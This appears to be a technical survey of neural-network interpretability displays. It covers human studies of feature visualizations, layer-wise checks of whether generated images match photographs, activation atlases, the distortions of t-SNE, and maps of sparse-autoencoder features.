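A participant can succeed at the prediction task with the wrong idea of what the unit detects. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' eyes. Most photographs that activate it will show a whole dog's face, and a participant who concludes that it detects dogs' faces will still pick the right query. A generated image ought to help here, because it could show the eye without the rest of the dog.

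To test this, Zimmermann and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered about 16% of it with a plain square 90 pixels wide. A program tried every position for the square and kept the two copies with the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw these two copies, the original photograph and nine reference images, and had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

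In the dog example, one copy might hide the eyes and the other an ear. Someone who thinks the channel detects whole faces has little reason to prefer either copy, and the general look of the scene doesn't help because both copies come from the same photograph. The right answer depends on which change lowers the activation, so the task more directly tests causal understanding, which is knowing what would happen if one thing changed and the rest stayed the same.

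The study recruited 323 crowdworkers, and the analysis used 50 in each of five conditions. Participants were right about 68% of the time with generated images and 60% with no references. They were right 66% to 67% of the time with the other three displays: real examples, a mixture of five real and four generated images, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that activated the channel most. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others.

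People did better than chance without references because they could guess that a network responds to prominent objects. Two mechanical rules did even better. Choosing the copy that hides less of the main object and choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer region were each right 63% of the time. People who saw nine carefully selected images therefore scored only about four or five percentage points higher than a rule that uses no information about the channel.

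Inattentive crowdworkers do not seem to be the reason, since two of the researchers completed every trial themselves and scored only one to six points higher. Accuracy varied much more between channels. One that apparently responds to yellow and black was easy, but for most, accuracy was close to chance or just above it.

This result undercuts the main argument for generated images, since they gave no detectable advantage on the task they were supposed to do best. Real examples also lost the lead they had in the original task. Much of that lead may have come from matching whole scenes, which helps with sorting photographs but doesn't identify the cause of an activation. The evidence for this is not very strong, because all five scores fall within eight points of each other and each has a margin of error of three to five points. The fixed-size square is also imprecise, and often cannot cover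 an eye without covering half the face.

### Tests of MACO and VITAL

Both of these studies used GoogLeNet and the 2017 method, so they do not show how well people can interpret the images that newer methods generate for newer networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used the two-choice task to test nine networks, but most human tests of images from newer methods have come from the people who invented those methods.

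Fel and colleagues tested their method, MACO, with a version of the covering task. They analysed 174 of the 191 people they recruited, excluding those who scored significantly below chance. Each person saw MACO images with or without the transparency mask, images from the 2017 method, or no images. Everyone answered 57 questions about three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

In a pilot, people who saw no images were already right 83% of the time, because the less harmful square often landed on the background. For the final version, the researchers moved that square so that it covered a different object or another part of the same one.

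MACO's images without the mask multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.5 compared with no images, and by about 1.9 compared with the 2017 images. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would therefore be right about 79% of the time with MACO's unmasked images. Adding the mask made no significant difference. The 2017 images were not significantly better than no images. People found the vision transformer the hardest of the three networks.

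MACO is thus an improvement, but the units in this study were output classes such as hot dog, broccoli and peacock, which a designer can explain by printing their names. People need pictures most when they study unnamed units in the middle of the network, and this study did not include such units.

Görgün and colleagues did include such units when they tested VITAL. In their main study, 58 participants rated how well an image matched a class name, rated how well an image of an inner neuron matched real image crops that activate it, and described an image in their own words without any hint. VITAL did best in all three tasks.

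The ratings for inner neurons are weak evidence because VITAL builds its images from the activations of the same kind of crops, so a close match is expected. The free descriptions are more convincing. Descriptions of VITAL's images were much closer in meaning to the right class than those of MACO's or DeepInversion's images, according to an automatic measure. But they covered only classes, where VITAL has the same advantage.

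A second study, with 42 people, used the covering task on ResNet50. For inner neurons, people were right 95.24% of the time with VITAL, 88.89% with MACO and 87.30% with the 2017 method. These percentages are consistent with each person answering three such questions per method, or 126 answers per method. If so, VITAL had eight more correct answers than MACO, which had only two more than the 2017 method. MACO's clear advantage on classes may therefore not carry over to inner neurons.

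The 2017 method scored 87% here and about 68% in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, although both studies generated the images in the same way. The networks, neurons and photographs differed, and the questions in the later study were evidently easier. Scores from different studies therefore cannot show that VITAL's images are better than photographs. That comparison requires a group that sees only real examples, which neither the MACO study nor the VITAL studies had.

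### Objections to the tests

One objection to the original task is that it favours photographs, because reference photographs will resemble query photographs in ways unrelated to the channel. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to explain how networks behave on natural images, so natural queries are the right test. They add that generated images are supposed to leave out the incidental details of real photographs, which should have helped if it made the generated images more precise. I find this reply convincing for predicting behaviour on ordinary photographs, but less so for finding the cause of an activation. The covering task, where photographs did no better than generated images, supports that distinction.

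The generated images also activated their channels roughly ten times as strongly as the photographs did. The researchers had no simple way to correct for this difference. When they stopped the optimizer as soon as its images matched the photographs in activation, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

The extreme queries make the task easier than real use. The strong query ranked around 100th of 50,000 photographs, and the weak one came from the bottom 20. The researchers chose them to measure the best people could do. In the covering task, accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, which suggests that less extreme queries would lower the scores. People who see nine striking examples would therefore probably be right less than 92% of the time about photographs that activate the unit moderately.

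A participant can also find the right query by ruling out the wrong one, and several people in the 2020 study reported doing so. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which show almost nothing about what the unit detects. If the weak references were no help, accuracy would have dropped to chance, or 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, so some of the accuracy in these experiments comes from knowing what a unit does not respond to.

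Participants may also do better with photographs partly because they can rule out the weak query, which resembles weak photographs more than it resembles generated images. Ruling out can't explain the whole advantage, because photographs still led by 73% to 65% when Borowski and colleagues showed one strong reference and no weak ones.

A deeper objection is that predicting one unit is not the same as understanding a network. The researchers say their task cannot show whether the images help with other jobs, such as comparing networks. The task may not even show that people understand the unit. After looking through the trials, Borowski and colleagues wrote that they were often surprised that participants had answered correctly, and couldn't tell how. People can match colours and textures without being able to describe what they matched.

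Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating an option. Participants either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they thought a feature fired, or described the feature in a few words. The researchers analysed answers from 377 people about features from six vision transformers. Each display combined one MACO image, nine real examples and heatmaps of where the feature fired, so we cannot tell from the results how much the generated image contributed and how much the real examples did.

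The results suggest that people's confidence is a poor basis for choosing a display. Participants describing features from the vision model DINOv2 were the most confident, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but their descriptions of the same feature agreed least, and other participants were worst at locating that model's features. Average confidence also varied little between models (from 3.38 to 3.68), which is another reason not to rely on it.

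### What to put on the screen

This evidence suggests that designers should start with real examples and show about nine. If there is room for only one picture, a photograph is the better choice for helping people predict what a unit will do. The evidence comes from an old network, but none of these studies showed that newer generated images work better than photographs, and photographs are easier to produce.

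Weakly activating examples are worth adding in a separate, clearly labeled group. They give the reader a contrast, and accuracy tended to rise when they appeared. They should not replace any strong examples, because readers still need to see what the unit detects.

Showing where in each photograph the unit responds probably also helps. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features became significantly easier to interpret when the display included the most activating patch and the class along with the whole image. The blurred photographs in the covering task also highlighted the most activating patch and brought no gain, but they removed the surroundings, which a crop placed next to the full photograph keeps. A heatmap is another option, and Colin and colleagues used one for every example.

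Generated images are still worth including, though less prominently than in the displays of 2017 and 2018. Averages hide large differences between channels. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, four of ten people were right about one channel with generated references, but nine of ten were right with photographs. For another channel it was the other way round. Ten answers per channel is very little data, but the pattern suggests that each kind of image sometimes shows something the other doesn't. Mixing the two neither raised nor lowered the average in the covering task.

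Generated images are best used to check the explanation suggested by real examples. If the photographs all show dogs but the generated image shows only fur, the network may be detecting either dogs or fur. The reader can test this by covering the dog's face or trying a photograph of a fur coat. Several generated images are better than one for this purpose, and on newer networks a method such as MACO or VITAL is safer than the 2017 method. The display should label the images as generated so that readers don't mistake the optimizer's style for something the network detects.

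A display can also let readers test themselves. Participants without a technical background said that seeing the right answer after each trial helped them learn new strategies. A page about a unit could hide its activations for a few new photographs, let the reader guess which are high, and then reveal them. The photographs should produce moderate activations as well as extreme ones, since a reader may sort the extremes correctly with only a vague idea of what the unit responds to.

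## Checking whether a generated image reflects a unit's ordinary behaviour

Using a generated image to check an explanation only works if the image activates the unit for the same reasons that photographs do. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that feature visualization establishes a causal link, because the optimizer added everything in the image to increase the unit's activation. That is true of the generated image, but photographs may activate the unit for a different reason.

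The four-pixel unit from the explanation of the optimizer shows how this can happen. On photographs it mostly detects edges, although stripes activate it more. If the layer below has one detector for each pattern, a clean edge produces 8 in the edge detector and 0 in the stripe detector, while stripes produce 0 and 12. The unit's activation is high in both cases, so only the activations in the layer below show that the two images reached it through different detectors.

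### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Don't trust your eyes*. They applied it to the final layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for one class, so it is clear what each unit should respond to. Photographs of cats share features such as paws and whiskers, so they should activate similar units in earlier layers, and a good generated image of a cat should activate those units too.

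For each layer, the test measures how similar the activations are for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a generated image with a photograph of its class. It then computes

score = (generated − different) / (same − different)

A score of 1 means the generated image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, if the average similarity to photographs of the class were 0.25 for the generated image, 0.2 for photographs of other things and 0.4 for other photographs of the class, the score would be 0.25.

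Spearman's rank correlation measures the similarity by ranking a layer's activations for each image and checking how well the two rankings agree. Only the order matters, so activating every unit ten times as strongly as a photograph does not lower a generated image's score.

Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random, made ten images of each with the 2017 method, and compared them with photographs that GoogLeNet had classified correctly. They sampled the possible pairs because comparing all 1,000 classes across the network's 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years.

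The average score stayed near 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. In many early and middle layers, generated images of cats were about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza were. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues would accept a difference in low-level features such as colour, but they expected a match in the layers that respond to parts of objects. The rise near the end is weak evidence of a match, because the optimizer forces the final unit to fire and that activation has to come from the layers just before it.

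Görgün and colleagues found a related problem in ResNet50. When they fed the class images back into the network, it assigned only 21% of those from the 2017 method and 29% of those from MACO to the intended class, compared with 99.9% for their own method, VITAL. An image can evidently raise one class's score while activating features that favour other classes.

A generated image that takes an unusual route through the network still shows a pattern that activates the unit, which may be useful for studying adversarial examples, for instance. But it is poor evidence of what the unit does when the network processes a photograph.

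### What a low or high score means

An ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain the generated images' low scores. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and from NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. In both datasets, photographs of the same class were more similar to each other than generated images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

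Differences in layout may explain part of the low scores. The comparison uses every channel at every position, or 802,816 values in the largest layer. Photographs of a class often share a composition, with the animal in the middle and the ground below, while a generated image may repeat an eye or an ear across the whole image. The generated image could therefore activate the same channels as the photographs but at different positions, and still get a low score. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show whether a low score comes from layout or from different channels being active.

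The result also comes from ten classes, one network and one method, and Geirhos and colleagues note that other networks might behave differently. The same question applies to newer methods whose images look more natural. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, for example, relies on MACO to keep its images within the natural range, but natural spatial frequencies do not guarantee natural activations deeper in the network.

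A misleading image can also get a high score. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit detects only the grass. A realistic generated picture of a cow on grass would pass the test and still mislead the viewer into thinking the unit detects the cow.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the optimizer from a photograph instead of noise and penalises changes to the photograph's activations in a chosen layer, so its images pass the similarity test almost by design. The images were even more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other, while conventional feature visualizations failed again. But when the optimizer raised the "school bus" score on a photograph of an iguana, it added bus-like features that the network had not found there. The method therefore needs an attribution map to hide changes in regions that did not matter.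 In a small test of how well people could predict unusual activations, accuracy was 58.4% with these images, 55.9% with the strongest dataset examples and 50.3% with no explanation.

### Two units with the same peak

Even a generated image that the network processes along its usual route shows only what activates the unit most. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing this does not guarantee that a viewer can correctly predict the unit's activation on other images. Their proof assumes an easier task than viewers face in practice, in which the optimizer finds the exact images with the highest and lowest activations and the viewer knows both activations.

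Two hypothetical units respond to x, the share of a dog's head visible in a picture. Unit A computes ReLU(2x − 1), and unit B computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x).

| Share of head visible | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, and they differ everywhere in between. B reaches its maximum early, but a very slight slope from 0.5 onwards would make the whole head its only peak. A viewer who sees an empty picture and a whole head for each unit cannot tell the units apart. A guess of 0.5 for the half-visible head is wrong by 0.5 for both units, and any other guess is worse for one of them.

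The theorem extends this to any rule for interpreting the images. For every unit, there is another of the same general kind with the same two extremes, and the rule is wrong about at least one of them by at least half the range. This holds for arbitrary functions, neural networks, and functions that only rise or only fall. Knowing that the function is convex (it never bends downwards) reduces the guaranteed error to a quarter of the range, but the viewer still can't be sure whether the unit's response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

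A viewer who knows more about the function can infer more from the generated images. If the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, images close to the peak must also have high activations. If the function is a straight line with a single input, two points determine it. With two inputs, the maximum and minimum images may not determine even a linear function. For example, one unit might measure how bright the left pixel is and another how dark the right pixel is. An image with a bright left pixel and a dark right pixel maximizes both units, and the reverse image minimizes both, but two bright pixels maximize the first unit and minimize the second. A penalty on departures from grey would help here, because the optimizer would leave the irrelevant pixel grey. Geirhos and colleagues mention that such penalties can help with linear functions, but most units in a deep network are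 not that simple.

This worst-case result explains why nobody can promise that a generated image is informative about an unknown unit, but it doesn't show that most images mislead. People predicted activations better than chance from generated images, which suggests that many real units behave roughly as viewers expect. Geirhos and colleagues reply that viewers can't know in advance which units these are. Researchers don't yet know how often training produces units whose generated images mislead. Dataset examples have the same limit, since two units can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs and still respond differently to the rest.

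Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualization useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. They recommend pairing generated images with dataset examples and running the layer-by-layer test on every new method. They also advise outside auditors not to rely on visualizations, because someone with access to a network can alter them without changing the network's normal behaviour.

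### Looking at weaker activations

Pairing a generated image with the nine photographs that activate a unit most strongly adds little information about the rest of the unit's range. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on the network comes from such photographs. They set the channels of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. The 100 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on average. Each of them mattered about seven or eight times as much as a typical photograph, but together they made up only 0.2% of the set. The top 10% of photographs accounted for 31% of the effect, and the top half for 77%.

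Images that activate a unit more weakly can also show a different subject. One channel in that network responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. An image optimized for peak activation would probably show only the snow. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels units automatically, and its labels fitted the top 0.1% of photographs well, but the top 1% and 5% often showed things only slightly related to the label. Colour labels fitted better than object labels across this wider range. People's predictions also get worse on less extreme images. The text examples that most strongly activate units in a language model can be similarly misleading.

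*Curve Detectors* thoroughly checks a GoogLeNet unit across its full range of activations. The unit's generated images always show a curve at a particular angle, even when a diversity term pushes them to differ. The researchers sampled photographs at every level of activation. Strong activations came from curves like the one in the generated image, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations, and the categories separated cleanly by activation level.

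The unit fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, so clear curves make up a tiny share of those cases. Counting cases may be the wrong measure, since a barely active unit has little influence on the next layer. The researchers therefore multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs. By that measure, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's activity. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labeller missed. They did find faint curves in many of those images, but 45% is a lot to attribute to noise and missed curves.

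The choice of unit matters too. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found features that were fairly easy to interpret at all levels of activation, including detectors for curve angles that no known neuron covered. It presents examples but does not test the pattern systematically.

### Changing the input and building the unit by hand

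Many of the photographs that activate the curve unit most strongly show clocks. More photographs may not settle whether the unit detects clocks or curves, but testing it on drawings of curves that aren't part of a clock can. The researchers drew curves with different angles, radii and colours, and some of these drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. They also drew sharp corners, which activated it less, and the activation rose as they rounded the corners.

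A graph of how the activation changes with one property, such as angle, is called a tuning curve. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also uses tuning curves, for units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. A tuning curve shows how a unit responds below its peak activation, at least for the property that the researcher chose to vary. It can also reveal unexpected behaviour, as when barely visible changes in angle or curvature shifted the curve unit's activation by several standard deviations. The approach takes more work for complicated objects. For a dog detector, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles.

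Researchers can also test their understanding of a unit by building it themselves. *Curve Circuits* (2021) tested its account of how GoogLeNet detects curves by setting the weights of a small network by hand to match that account. The handmade units responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did, which would be unlikely if the account were badly wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues propose training networks whose structure makes their visualizations more reliable, for example by making the units more linear. Their evidence is preliminary. Across 84 GoogLeNet units, people interpreted a unit better if the optimizer's direction changed little over its first few steps (a correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and people's scores). The relationship was weaker when measured over all 512 steps, and a second measure of linearity showed no relationship.

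### A checking procedure

1. Generate several images, write down what they suggest the unit detects, and add at least one rival explanation, such as clocks instead of curves.
2. Compare the generated images with photographs in the earlier layers. For a unit that has no class, use its strongest photographs in place of the class photographs. If the generated images are no closer to these than to unrelated photographs, treat them only as a source of ideas.
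3. Sample photographs from the whole range of activations, including zero. Ask someone who can't see the activations to sort them by the proposed explanation.
4. Draw or edit images so that the explanations predict different activations, and test several intermediate values as well as the extremes.
5. Set the unit to zero on photographs from different parts of the range, and see whether the network's output changes as the explanation predicts.

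## Drawing a map of everything a layer represents

The checks in the previous section deal with one unit at a time, but a single layer of GoogLeNet has hundreds of units, and they usually fire in combination. An activation atlas is a map of the combinations that occur in practice, with a generated image in each region. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) compares units to letters and these combinations to words. It is easy to read too much into an atlas, because flattening a layer to two dimensions creates some of the structure in the map.

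### From a million photographs to one map

1. The program runs one million random ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet. In a middle layer, each photograph produces a list of around 500 numbers at each of 196 positions. The program keeps the list from one random position per photograph, avoiding the edges.
2. An algorithm called UMAP, or an older one called t-SNE, gives each list a place on a flat page and tries to keep similar lists close together.
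3. The program lays a grid over the page and averages all the lists that fall in each cell.
4. An optimizer generates an image for each average, using the 2017 method.
5. The program labels each cell with the class that its activations support most, according to their average attribution. It can also draw a cell larger if more activations fall in it.

Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough. The whole process took between several minutes and several hours.

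Carter and colleagues had to change the optimizer's objective for the fourth step. The usual objective multiplies the image's activations by the cell's average, term by term, and adds the products. Suppose the average is (1, 0), so only the first of two channels is active. An image with activations (4, 0) scores 4 and one with activations (5, 5) scores 5, although the second image also activates a channel that was inactive in the cell. They therefore multiply the score by a power of the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the image's activations and the cell's average. With a power of one, the scores become 4 and about 3.5, so the first image, which matches the cell better, now scores higher.

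The class labels are least reliable in early layers. Without its surroundings, a texture is weak evidence for any class, so the attributions in these layers are tiny and the top class is fairly arbitrary.

In the atlas of one middle layer, the top left contains animal heads, with fur below them, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which blends into beaches and water. Some water cells support the classes "starfish" or "hippopotamus" although no animal is visible in them. Another region shows people, and its cells support classes of things people use or wear, such as "hammer" and "bow tie". ImageNet has very few classes for people, so a list of the network's 1,000 classes would give little hint that this layer represents them.

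Atlases of several layers show concepts combining. Sand and water appear separately in the middle layer, where both support the class "sandbar", and together in one image in a late layer. The reader has to find matching regions by eye, because each layer gets its own projection and similar features land in unrelated places. Carter and colleagues say the same problem makes it hard to learn anything by comparing atlases of two slightly different networks.

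### Frying pans, woks and noodles

An atlas can also show how a network tells two similar classes apart. Carter and colleagues keep only activations with a large attribution to the two classes, then plot each one horizontally by the difference between its two attributions and vertically using t-SNE. Horizontal position therefore has an exact meaning, which it lacks in the full atlas.

Most of the differences between "frying pan" and "wok" are unsurprising. According to OpenAI, whose researchers worked on the atlas with Google's, frying pans are squarer, and woks are rounder and deeper. But the wok side also contains something like noodles, strongly attributed to the class "carbonara". If the network uses noodles as evidence for a wok, adding them to a photograph of a frying pan should change its answer. OpenAI reports that noodles in the corner of the photograph fooled the network 45% of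 the time. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans.

A second comparison, between "grey whale" and "great white shark", showed a pattern on the shark side that resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The same detector apparently responds to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball".

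Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. About two in five photographs switched to the predicted class, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the pictures did more than cover up evidence for the right answer.

This is better evidence than most displays of network internals have, because the prediction could have failed. But Carter and colleagues say that not every comparison reveals a working patch, so the success rate describes comparisons that looked promising. Random noise is a weak control for noodles, since a picture of rice or soup might have worked as well. And the predictions came from the generated images and the attributions, so their success isn't evidence that the layout of the full atlas is accurate.

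In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) used atlases to form a hypothesis, then tested it without atlases. They trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its second-to-last layer and one with 2,048. Both were 99.0% accurate. The wide network's atlas had separate groups for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar, and the narrow network's did not. This suggested that the wide network kept information it didn't need for its task.

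If so, that information should help with a new task. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained networks of different widths to predict how far a digit had been shifted sideways. They then froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer to identify the digit. All the networks did about equally well on the first task, but the wider ones did much better on the second. Gilboa and Gur-Ari acknowledge that part of the gain came from removing a bottleneck, because the narrowest layers had fewer numbers than the image has pixels. Past that width, performance kept improving, but more slowly. They also found that wider networks did better with colour photographs, where the networks first learned broad categories and then had to separate the finer classes within them.

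### What two dimensions cannot keep

A page cannot preserve all the distances between points in a space of 500 dimensions, so a projection has to give some of them up. t-SNE concentrates on neighbours. For each point i, it converts the distance d to every other point j into an affinity,

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where σᵢ sets how far point i "looks" for neighbours. It then moves the points around the page until affinities computed from their positions there are as close as possible to the original ones.

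These affinities say little about how far apart two groups are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, point out that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves them unchanged, because the extra factor appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels. Take four points that form two pairs, and add 9,900 to each squared distance:

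| | Distance within a pair | Distance between pairs | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| After adding 9,900 | 99.5 | 100 | 0.005 |

The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. Its maximum is 1, and a score of 0 means they are hardly separated at all. t-SNE produces the same plots for the first row, which has two obvious clusters, and the second, where all four points are almost equally far apart.

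The result holds for every value of perplexity, the setting that controls how many neighbours count, so trying other values does not expose the problem, but measuring distances in the original space does. The plot does correctly show that each point's nearest neighbour is its partner. Bergam and colleagues expect the problem to matter in practice because points in high-dimensional data are often nearly the same distance from each other.

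Density is unreliable for a related reason. t-SNE chooses a separate σ for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. Suppose one point has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, another has them at 10, 20 and 30, and everything else is too far away to matter. t-SNE makes σ ten times as large for the second point, so both points have the same affinities to their neighbours. A tight group and a loose one can therefore look equally dense, so the number of activations in an atlas cell is a poor guide to how tightly they cluster in the layer.

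The empty spaces in a map can also be absent from the data. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) scattered 2,000 points at random on a flat sheet in three dimensions. PCA, a simple linear projection, reproduced the sheet perfectly, while t-SNE produced patterns that were not in the data. Two common quality scores barely distinguished the plots, because they measure distances or neighbours point by point and each point had moved only a little.

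An alternative measure, the Gap Index, divides the plot into triangles with a data point at each corner. It compares each triangle's share of the total area in the plot with the share covered by the same three points in the original space. A triangle that covers 4% of the plot but only 1% of the original area gets (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.04, or 0.75, which means the projection stretched it. The program can colour stretched areas red and compressed ones blue behind the points. An atlas could use the same colouring to show readers which gaps to distrust.

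Outliers are also often hard to see on a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot draw one point far away from all the others, however extreme it is in the data. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. Someone who searches for unusual behaviour in a network by looking for isolated points on a t-SNE map may therefore miss the most unusual activations.

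Averaging the activations in each cell adds another distortion. Suppose one channel detects fur and another detects wheels, and the projection puts the activations (4, 0) and (0, 4) in the same cell. Their average is (2, 2), so the optimizer will draw something like a furry wheel, which neither source image contained. Averaging can also hide rare activations. If 99 activations in a cell are (4, 0) and one is (0, 4), the average is (3.96, 0.04), and the wheel disappears from the map.

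Carter and colleagues were aware of this and tried k-means and other clustering methods, which group activations in the original space. They found the resulting images less interpretable, and a grid made zooming easier. But they judged interpretability by eye, and a clear image of an average activation is still misleading if no photograph produces a similar activation. A designer could reduce the risk by showing a few of the photographs behind each cell and how much their activations differ.

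### Grouping activations before drawing them

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) object to averaging activations that are close together only in the two-dimensional layout. Their tool groups them in the original activation space and draws the groups as a network of linked nodes, called a mapper graph.

TopoAct uses 300,000 activations from GoogLeNet, 300 for each class. It computes the length of each activation vector, which is large when many units fire strongly, and divides the range of lengths into 70 overlapping intervals. Within each interval, it groups the activations into clusters by distance and draws each cluster as a node. Because the intervals overlap, some activations belong to two clusters, and the tool draws a line between any two clusters that share an activation. For example, with intervals of 0 to 10 and 7 to 17, an activation of length 8 falls in both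 and can link a cluster in one to a cluster in the other.

The result can have branches and loops. In one middle layer, a node of 381 activations contained mainly rugby balls, Indian elephants and wigs. One branch from it led to animal legs and the other to human faces, which explains the mixture because the rugby and elephant photographs included both kinds of feature. Rathore and colleagues highlighted the same activations on t-SNE and UMAP maps, using the atlas's perplexity of 50 for t-SNE, and found them scattered across both maps. They then applied PCA to about 86,000 activations from the surrounding region, and this time the activations from the branches formed separate groups.

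The method also works on text. In BERT, an older language model, one branching structure separated sentences with "me" from sentences with "my". A sentence with the dialect phrase "riding on me bike" fell among the "my" sentences, so the grouping reflected meaning as well as spelling.

A mapper graph also depends on arbitrary choices. The user decides what to measure about each activation, how many intervals to use, how much the intervals overlap and how close points must be to form a cluster. Rathore and colleagues warn that people may adjust these settings until they see what they want to see, so a branch that appears under only one combination deserves little trust.

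### Maps of features

Sparse autoencoders let each point on a map be a single feature with a written description, so the designer no longer needs to average unrelated activations to get something readable. It is still hard to display so many points and to decide what their positions should mean.

The map by Marcílio-Jr and Eler places features with similar descriptions together and uses several levels to handle the large number of features. The top level shows a selection of landmark features, and choosing one opens a map of the features it represents. One landmark represented 20 features, which separated into programming symbols, placeholder markers and list separators. The tool suggests looking for rare concepts among the isolated points. The t-SNE result on outliers is a reason for caution here, although the proof does not cover the UMAP-based method this map uses.

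*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also arranges features by description, and adds a search. The user types a concept, and the tool recommends a layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. It then marks the concept with a red pin on a UMAP map of that layer's 16,384 features and highlights the matching features. Zooming in divides the map into 10, 30 and then 90 labelled clusters.

ConceptViz also has a second plot for catching bad descriptions. It ranks text passages by how strongly they activate a feature and by how well they match the feature's description. For a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics", one passage that used "plant" to mean a factory ranked high on activation and low on similarity. The feature evidently responded partly to the word itself. Its position on the map could not have shown this, because that position is based only on the description.

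Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, argue against mapping every feature, since many are of poor quality. They start from a list of concepts instead. One of their lists has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. Their tool retrieves features whose descriptions are similar enough to a concept on the list, then arranges them by their directions in the model. Distance on this map is therefore meant to reflect how the model represents the features, whereas on the two maps above it reflects the wording of their descriptions.

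Next to the UMAP map, the tool draws a simpler kind of mapper graph. It covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space, makes each ball a node, and links balls that share a feature. Two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space. UMAP distorted the distance between them, but the graph kept them in one node. Another node contained features for sugar, honey and bee, on the border between food and animals.

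Starting from chosen concepts makes the map easier to read, but it leaves out anything the user didn't think to look for. Errors in the descriptions also carry over into the map. For example, a search for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News.

A tool can also list features in a table instead of drawing a map. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool for text classifiers that ranks features by their relation to the classifier's answers. In the paper's example, the classifier sorts news articles into four topics and the autoencoder has 6,144 features. To investigate why the classifier mistakes science articles for business ones, a user can rank features by how often that mistake occurs among the articles that activate them. If a feature activates on 200 articles and the classifier makes this mistake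 on 30 of them, the feature scores 15%.

Readers can use the ranking to answer a specific question, which they can rarely do with a map. But the ranking counts a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one, and a feature that fires in only a few articles can rank high by chance. It also shows only correlation, so a high-ranking feature may have no effect on the mistake.

### Few tests with people

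Most of the evidence for these displays consists of demonstrations by their designers.

| Display | What closeness or a link means | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation atlas | Similar activations, after projection | Patches tested on the network, no study with people |
| TopoAct | Clusters share activations | Worked examples and feedback from one language expert |
| Marcílio-Jr and Eler's map | Similar descriptions | One worked example |
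| ConceptViz | Similar descriptions | Two worked examples and a study with 12 students |
| Yan and colleagues' tool | Similar directions in the model | Worked examples |
| SAEfarer | No map; features ranked in a table | Pilot study with five PhD students |

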